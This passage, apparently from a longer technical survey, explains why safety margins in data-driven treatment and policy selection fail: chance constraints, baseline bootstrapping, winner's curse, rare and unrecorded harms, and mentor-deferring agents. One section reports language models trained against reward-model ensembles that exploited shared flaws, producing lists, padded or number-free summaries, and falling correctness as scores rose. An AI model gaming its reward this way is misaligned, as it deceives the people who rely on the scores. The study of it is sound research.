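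Kim and Jang also tested a fourth rule, which accounts for the size of overruns by limiting the average cost among the most expensive patients. At a nominal tolerance of 20%, its plans exceeded the budget about 1% to 3% of the time, compared with 6% to 12% for the chance-constraint rule. At equal overrun rates, the two rules' outcomes differed by less than a point on average in every setting except the engines, where one choice accounts for the difference. The fourth rule suits harms that grow with the size of the overrun, but a clinic can't infer from its tolerance how often patients will exceed the budget.

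### The price of a guaranteed tolerance

Kim and Jang tested the chance-constraint rule on 520 combinations of setting, budget and tolerance, and the mean overrun rate of the selected plans was within the tolerance in all of them. However, up to 47.9% of individual recommendations exceeded the nominal tolerance, as expected from the filter effect for a plug-in rule when useful plans lie close to the limit. At most 0.40% exceeded the certified ceiling, for which the theorem's bound is 5%.

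To guarantee the nominal tolerance itself, the clinic would subtract w from it and accept only plans whose estimated overrun rate is at or below the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every plan that passes has a true overrun rate within the nominal tolerance. Kim and Jang show that this tightened rule is also the robust version of their own rule, meaning the version that takes the worst case over all cost distributions within w of the observed one.

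Their results at different tolerances also show how much regret pessimism about estimates adds. The sepsis simulation used 200 cost samples per plan, for which w is 0.13, so guaranteeing a tolerance of 20% means applying the rule at 7%. Regret at 7% is between 36.4 and 42.0 points, which is 10 to 15 points more than at 20%. With 2,000 samples, w is 0.04 and the increase is about 4 points. The guarantee covers only chance variation in the samples, not a faulty model of costs.

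In the Drink Less trial, the chance-constraint rule achieved almost as much app use as the mean rule. With a budget of 15 notifications over 30 days, it achieved an estimated 2.63 uses per participant, compared with 2.66 for the mean rule and 2.28 for the upper-bound rule. Its policy exceeded the budget in an estimated 11.5% of cases. The tightened rule, with a threshold just over 10%, would reject this policy. Every other policy with a value above 2.17 averages more than 15 notifications, so the tightened rule's guarantee would mean losing at least 0.46 uses per participant, or about a sixth of the total. In theory, the tightened rule is certain to accept only policies with a true overrun rate of at most 20% − 2w, which is under 1%.

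### When the estimated costs are too low

Patients in worse condition receive more treatment, and Kim and Jang warn that a model fitted to such records can underestimate costs. To find out how much underestimation the rule could withstand, they lowered all the estimated costs in the sepsis setting by the same percentage:

| Costs underestimated by | Violations, chance-constraint rule |
|---|---|
| up to 10% | 0% |
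| 30% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 33.1% |

The mean rule had violation rates between 28.9% and 88.7% over the same range. The chance-constraint rule does better because a plan that keeps most patients within the budget usually has a mean cost well below it, which leaves room for error. But only a mean cost over the budget counts as a violation, so the overrun rate could pass 20% sooner than these figures suggest. The room for error also varies. In the intensive-care setting, an underestimate of 30% already led to a violation rate of 6.6%.

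Kim and Jang then replaced the artificial errors with models trained on simulated records. In the intensive-care setting, a ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large coefficients) made errors on single plans that ranged from 28% too low to 79% too high, although its average error, a 5.3% underestimate, was small compared with those in the table above. In 11.7% to 15.0% of cases, the chance-constraint rule selected a plan whose mean cost was over the budget. The overrun rate of its selections averaged about 32%, against a tolerance of 20%, and training on twenty times as many records hardly changed that rate.

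The certified ceiling of 33.1% still held, but the theorem no longer guaranteed it because the model's error exceeded w for 16 of the 25 plans. A second model, an ensemble of decision trees, overestimated costs by 2.5% on average and caused no violations. A small average error is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to use for selecting plans, because the search tends to select the plans whose costs the model underestimates most.

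### Ways to lower the price

More data reduce the loss of usefulness most when they concern useful plans near the limit. Suppose the clinic tests one plan against a 5% limit with a 95% bound, and wants the plan to pass 80% of the time. It needs about 250 trials if the true harm is 2%, about 2,700 if it is 4%, and about 11,000 if it is 4.5%. Spreading new trials evenly over the list wastes most of them on plans that are clearly unsafe or that the clinic would not choose.

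A sharper bound requires no extra data. The slack in Kim and Jang's theorem has to hold for every possible budget and for overrun rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. With 349 participants and 17 policies, the theorem allows a policy at most 36 overruns if the clinic wants to certify an overrun rate of at most 20%. An exact binomial bound with the same total error allows 49, if participants exceed the budget independently of one another. The policy that the tightened rule rejected had about 40, so the exact bound would certify it with no loss in usefulness.

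Longer lists of plans can also help by filling the gap between the best plan that passes and the best plan within the limit. On the tumour task, increasing the candidates from 50 to 10,000 raised the slack by only 30%, and the chance-constraint rule's tumour control rate rose from 86.1% to 90.0%.

Abstaining when no plan passes protects patients from an unsafe plan but leaves them with the default, which may be poor. With a tolerance of 5%, the chance-constraint rule selected nothing in 2.9% of cases in the intensive-care setting and 20.7% in the engine setting. Kim and Jang leave these cases out of their averages, so their reported regret doesn't include a clinic's loss from doing nothing, which a better default would reduce.

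The clinic can also follow existing practice only where it has few records, and keep the rest of a new plan. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call this method SPIBB. SPIBB counts the records for each pair of state and action. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the physicians' probability of choosing that action. The method optimises the rest of the policy freely.

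Suppose that, for one type of patient, physicians chose drug A at 120 of 200 visits, B at 70 and C at 10, and the threshold is 50 records. The new policy gives C to 5% of these patients, as the physicians did, and gives the other 95% whichever of A and B has the higher Q-value. Lucky or unlucky outcomes in the records for C can't change how often the policy uses it, so Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may use a rarely recorded action less often than the physicians did, but never more.

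*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* proves that, with high probability, the original version of SPIBB does at most slightly worse than existing practice. The permitted shortfall shrinks as the threshold rises. The variant has no such guarantee. The paper also reports tests on small simulated problems, repeated 100,000 times, that compared both the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB did better than earlier methods on both measures, and the variant was often the safer of the two versions. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) still classes the variant as a heuristic.

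The guarantee requires far more data than the experiments used. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that a more gradual version improved both safety and average performance with the threshold set at 10 records. At that threshold, for a problem with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between −1 and 1, the theorem's bound on the shortfall is well over 100, although no policy can fall short by more than 2. The good results at this threshold come only from simulation.

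SPIBB also needs to know the physicians' policy, and a clinic usually has only a record of what they did. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds when the clinic estimates the policy from that record. These guarantees are about reward, but the same reasoning should apply to a separate measure of harm. It would keep harm from rising much above its present level, which may already be over the limit.

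## Errors that the margin does not cover

Every guarantee so far assumes that the true harm is below its upper bound, except with a small stated probability. The usual margins allow for chance variation in the records, but not for a model with the wrong functional form or for harm that the records leave out. Collecting more records of the same kind can make these errors harder to notice, because the margin shrinks while the errors remain.

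### A wrong model with unlimited data

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives an example in which the analyst has unlimited data on every dose, assigned at random. The outcome rises in proportion to the dose up to a cut-off, then drops steeply to zero at the maximum dose. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If doses range from 0 to 1, the cut-off is 0.99 and the best outcome is 1, the fitted line has a slope of 0.995 and explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. It predicts the best outcome, 0.995, at the maximum dose, where the true outcome is 0.

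The standard error of the slope is zero, so a 95% lower bound for the maximum dose is also 0.995. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves give the same line. A line fitted to harm can fail in the same way if the harm jumps only at the highest doses.

A more flexible model could follow the drop, but flexible models need regularisation, a penalty that pulls poorly supported estimates towards zero. The paper's second example shows that regularisation can cause errors even when the model has the right form. In a version adapted to the clinic's estimates of harm, sicker patients spend more days in hospital, by the same amount under drugs A and B, and physicians almost always prescribed B. "Severity" and "severity while on B" are then nearly the same variable in the files, so we can't tell from the data which of them drives the extra days. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the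 squared coefficients, which is smallest when the effect is split equally between the two.

If each standard deviation of severity truly adds 2 days on both A and B, the model estimates that it adds 1 day on A and 2 on B. For a patient two standard deviations sicker than average, it predicts 2 extra days on A and 4 on B. The clinic would switch everyone sicker than average to A and expect to save 0.4 days per patient, but the true saving is zero.

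A second model fitted to separate data would predict the same false saving, because it splits the effect in the same way. The paper proves that this can continue as the dataset grows, if A becomes rarer and the penalty changes at a matching rate. The average prediction error then goes to zero, and an ensemble of models fitted to separate datasets would show almost no disagreement, but the false saving remains. If A kept a fixed share of the records and the clinic relaxed the penalty over time, the false saving would eventually disappear.

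### Shrinkage that makes unfamiliar drugs look safe

Pulling estimates towards zero is pessimistic for reward, because it makes an unfamiliar drug look useless. For harm it is optimistic, because the same drug looks safe. Suppose that the clinic estimates each drug's reaction rate separately, with a ridge penalty of 90. This has the same effect as adding 90 imaginary patients who had no reaction. The last column adds a 95% margin for how much the estimate would vary between datasets:

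| Drug | Records | Reactions | Shrunk estimate | Estimate plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,000 | 60 | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| Newer | 10 | 2 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Never used | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a limit of 5%, the clinic rejects the standard drug and approves the other two, although one in five patients reacted to the newer drug. The estimate for the drug nobody has used is zero in every possible dataset, so its margin is zero too.

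The best remedy is to shrink harm estimates towards a high value. If 10% of the imaginary patients had a reaction, the three estimates would be 6.3%, 11% and 10%, and no drug would pass. The clinic then has to justify choosing 10%, as it would any other prior.

### A reported gain of 60% where the true gain is zero

The paper also tests these problems in a simulation of a real task. A resettlement agency in the United States assigns refugees to locations and wants as many as possible to have a job after 90 days. The simulation has 43 locations. A refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal score and a location score, so nobody is especially suited to any particular place. If every location is full, reassigning people can't change the expected number of jobs.

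In each run, a model learned from data on 33,000 past refugees and then assigned 1,000 new ones to the locations where it predicted the most employment. The same model estimated a gain from these assignments even though the true gain was zero. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model originally proposed for this task, the estimated gain was around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

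Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. Evaluating the plan with models trained on resampled data removed most of the error for one type, reduced it for the boosted trees, and left it unchanged for the third. According to the paper, these results don't show that any type is safe, because the ranking changed in other versions of the simulation.

Inverse probability weighting does not use the predictive model. It uses data only from the refugees who went where the new plan would have sent them, and weights each in inverse proportion to the probability of that assignment. In the simulation, its estimates were right on average but varied too much to be useful.

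*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to real data by re-evaluating the assignments that the same researchers proposed in 2018. The model had predicted that those assignments would raise employment by 13.2 percentage points, from a rate of 33.7%. The estimated gain was 14.2 points with weighting (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8) and 9.6 points with a method that combines weighting with the model's predictions (−4.5 to 23.6). Both intervals include zero, but most of the paper's other versions of the analysis gave intervals above zero.

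Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation may have made their models underestimate the best matches, which would offset the usual optimism. Their results are good evidence that the original gains were not mostly false. The simulation shows only that the method would have produced large estimated gains whether or not they were real.

Their intervals are also far too wide to check a limit on harm. Suppose the clinic's new plan prescribes a drug that physicians gave to 1 patient in 50. Only about 20 of 1,000 test patients would have received the treatment the plan recommends. Even if none of them had a reaction, the upper bound on the reaction rate would be about 14%.

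### Harm too rare to appear in the files

If a plan causes a fatal reaction in 1 patient in 2,000, a record of 1,000 patients shows no such reaction 61% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, this still happens 37% of the time. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, warn that an estimate based on N samples will often put such a risk at zero when it is below 1 in N. (They say that this happens at least half the time, but for a single plan named in advance that is true only below about 0.7 in N.)

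A transport example with 1,000 samples illustrates the problem. An optimiser searched for decisions with lower and lower probabilities of failure. For every target under 1%, the true probability of failure was well above the target, and it never fell below 1 in 1,000, however strict the target became. Once a decision has no failures in the sample, its estimated risk is zero, so a stricter target can't rule it out.

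An exact upper bound avoids this mistake, since it is 0.3% after 1,000 patients without an incident. But then no plan can meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. To go further without more data, the clinic has to extrapolate from harms that are common enough to count. Suppose that 1 patient in 10 spends more than 5 days in hospital and 1 in 100 spends more than 10. These frequencies exactly fit a rule in which every doubling of the stay makes it ten times rarer, but also one in which every 5 extra days does. Under the first rule, 1 patient in 10,000 will stay more than 40 days, compared with 1 in 100 million under the second.

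Deo and Murthy extrapolate the decisions themselves. They solve the problem for failure rates that the data can support, then extend the solutions along the path their theory predicts for stricter targets. Under their assumptions, the result is close to the safest decision available for its cost, even at failure rates far below 1 in N. The assumptions are mild by statistical standards, but they require extremes to follow the same pattern as moderately rare outcomes. A fatal interaction with a drug that none of the recorded patients took would break that pattern.

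### Harm that nobody recorded

Resettlement agencies record employment after 90 days because few other aspects of a refugee's welfare are easy to track. Even a perfect confidence interval for that figure doesn't cover the refugee's health or whether the job lasts.

The clinic's count of serious reactions has the same weakness. Suppose other hospitals treat half the reactions and the clinic never hears of them. A plan with a true rate of 8% then has a recorded rate of 4%. With enough records, the margin becomes negligible and the plan meets the 5% limit. If the clinic knew half the reactions were missing for every plan, it could halve the limit.

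The share of harm that goes unrecorded can differ between plans, and a limit on recorded harm favours plans with more unrecorded harm. Suppose drug A causes falls that bring 6% of patients back to the clinic. Drug B causes such falls in 2%, but it also causes depression in another 10%, which the files don't track. If the limit allows 2% but not 6%, only B passes, even though it harms 12% of patients in total. A larger margin makes the selection worse here, because it removes plans with recorded harm first.

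Staying close to existing practice gives some protection because it keeps unrecorded harm from rising far above its present level. The clinic can also widen its definition of cost, for example by following up patients who leave, but this only covers harms that somebody has thought of.

### Models that agree because they share an error

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the members of an ensemble agree but are wrong. They trained reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a text, and used ensembles of five to train language models. In some ensembles, the members differed only in the random seed of their final training. In others, they had also gone through separate initial training on general text, which made them more diverse.

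The more diverse ensembles did better. When they picked the best of many candidate summaries, an automatic judge rated their choice above the language model's ordinary output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the less diverse ensembles and 85.3% for single models. But even they failed when all the members gave high scores to the same superficial feature. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human ratings, but roughly half of the language model's answers after it was trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for general quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. The short summaries are also a case of unrecorded harm, because the score didn't measure how informative a summary was.

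Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to understate uncertainty far from their training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Giving each network its own training targets does not prevent this if the networks all learn from the same records.

The mathematics is simple. Suppose that each model's error is the sum of a shared part *c* and an individual part *u*, all independent of one another. For J models,

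variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use these formulas to separate the error that averaging removes from the error that disagreement can detect. The error that the models share doesn't appear in their disagreement, and adding models doesn't reduce it.

Suppose the shared part of the models' error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the individual part 1 point. The average of ten such models is then only as accurate as the average of 1.1 independent ones. It is typically off by 3 points, but the models disagree by only about 1. Suppose also that the clinic uses them to compare a hundred plans, all with a true harm of 10%, and that the errors for different plans are independent and normally distributed. The lowest of the hundred estimates averages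 2.4%. A margin of two standard deviations of the disagreement adds about 2 points, so the plan with the lowest estimate will usually pass a 5% limit.

No analysis of the models' own outputs can reveal the error they share. If a plan's true harm were higher and every model's error on it were lower by the same amount, the estimates would be identical. Afrin and Shihab conclude that someone has to compare the estimates with an outside measurement. They suggest using two measurements whose errors are unrelated, because errors in a single measurement would look exactly like errors the models share. The clinic could compare its models' estimates with both laboratory tests and patient interviews.

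A more varied panel of models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models together scored a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems during training. The share of correct answers rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined score kept rising.

### Selecting plans whose uncertainty is understated

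The margin is itself an estimate, so the search can favor plans for which it is too small. Suppose the clinic compares several plans like the earlier one, each with a true harm of 6% against a limit of 5%. The standard error of each harm estimate is 2 points, which calls for a margin of 3.3 points. For one plan in ten, the ensemble puts the standard error at 0.5 points, which gives a margin of 0.8 points.

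| Stated standard error | Share of plans | Chance of passing | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (correct) | 90% | 1.6% | 44% |
| 0.5 points (too low) | 10% | 18% | 56% |

The margin is correct for 90% of plans, but the 10% with an understated margin make up more than half of the approvals. In a list of twenty plans, two of them with understated margins, the chance that at least one plan passes is 50%, compared with 28% if every margin were correct.

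A calibration test that averages over all plans can miss these understated margins, just as a small average error can occur even when a few plans are badly underestimated. The best check is to test the selected plan on new patients, because the result doesn't depend on the ensemble's estimate of its own accuracy.

### Using a larger margin

A larger margin covers some of these errors. If the clinic knows that its model understates harm by at most 3 points, it can add 3 points to every estimate. But the figure of 3 has to come from outside the model.

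Multiplying the stated uncertainty is less reliable. In the last example, doubling the margins raises the correctly stated margin to 6.6 points, which is above the limit, so a plan with that margin fails even if its estimated harm is zero. A plan with a true harm of 6% and an understated margin still passes 9% of the time. The clinic makes fewer wrong approvals, but every approval it still makes from this list is wrong.

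Guarding against every distribution near the observed one can greatly raise the cost of decisions when the permitted failure rate is low. Deo and Murthy prove that under the most common definitions of "near", including relative entropy, the cost of the safest decisions becomes exponentially higher than necessary as that rate approaches zero. Definitions that preserve the tail behaviour of each separate risk lead to much lower costs, but using them requires knowing that behaviour.

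With a large enough margin, the clinic approves nothing and falls back on its default, so its patients are only as safe as that default. If the default is the standard drug, with 60 reactions in 1,000 patients, it is probably over the limit too. If the default is no treatment, patients with high blood pressure face a higher risk of stroke, and the files may contain so few untreated patients that the clinic's estimate of that risk is also an extrapolation.

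### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the strongest argument for more pessimism. They describe an idealised agent that starts with a list of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes. At each step it does the following:

1. It collects the most probable models until they cover more than a share β of the total probability.
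2. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst case over those models.
3. It asks a mentor, such as a physician, to choose the action if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or, with some randomness, if the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward.

Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. The probability that the agent, and not the mentor, ever causes it for the first time is at most

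(1 − β) / (c × w)

where *w* is the initial probability of the true model. The factor *c* belongs to an imaginary copy of the true world in which the event makes all later rewards zero, and is the copy's initial probability divided by *w*.

Until the event happens, the copy and the true model predict the same observations, so no data can make the copy less probable relative to the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers. Any policy that would immediately cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or asks the mentor.

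This argument covers harms that nobody recorded as a cost or knew how to describe. No other method in this area does that by widening the margin alone. However, the argument requires the list of models to include the true world. It also requires that some program, which nobody needs to know, can tell from the agent's past observations and actions whether an action brings about the event, within a set limit on computing time and memory.

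The required β can be very close to 1. If the true model starts with a probability of one in a million and *c* is one in a thousand, the agent can leave out at most 5 parts in 100 billion of the total probability to keep the bound at 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model becomes more probable. If its probability came close to 1, the agent could leave out 5 parts in 100,000.

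Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can even outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But the results on reward don't limit how long this takes, so an agent in a clinic might defer to the mentor for as long as the clinic operates. Cohen and Hutter accept that the method is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and leave practical approximations to later work.

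The mentor is the default in this scheme, and the theorem does not limit the harm the mentor causes. It also does not prevent the agent from repeating something that has already happened. If the physicians' prescriptions already cause an unrecorded side effect in some patients, the agent may keep prescribing the same drugs, and even prescribe them more often.
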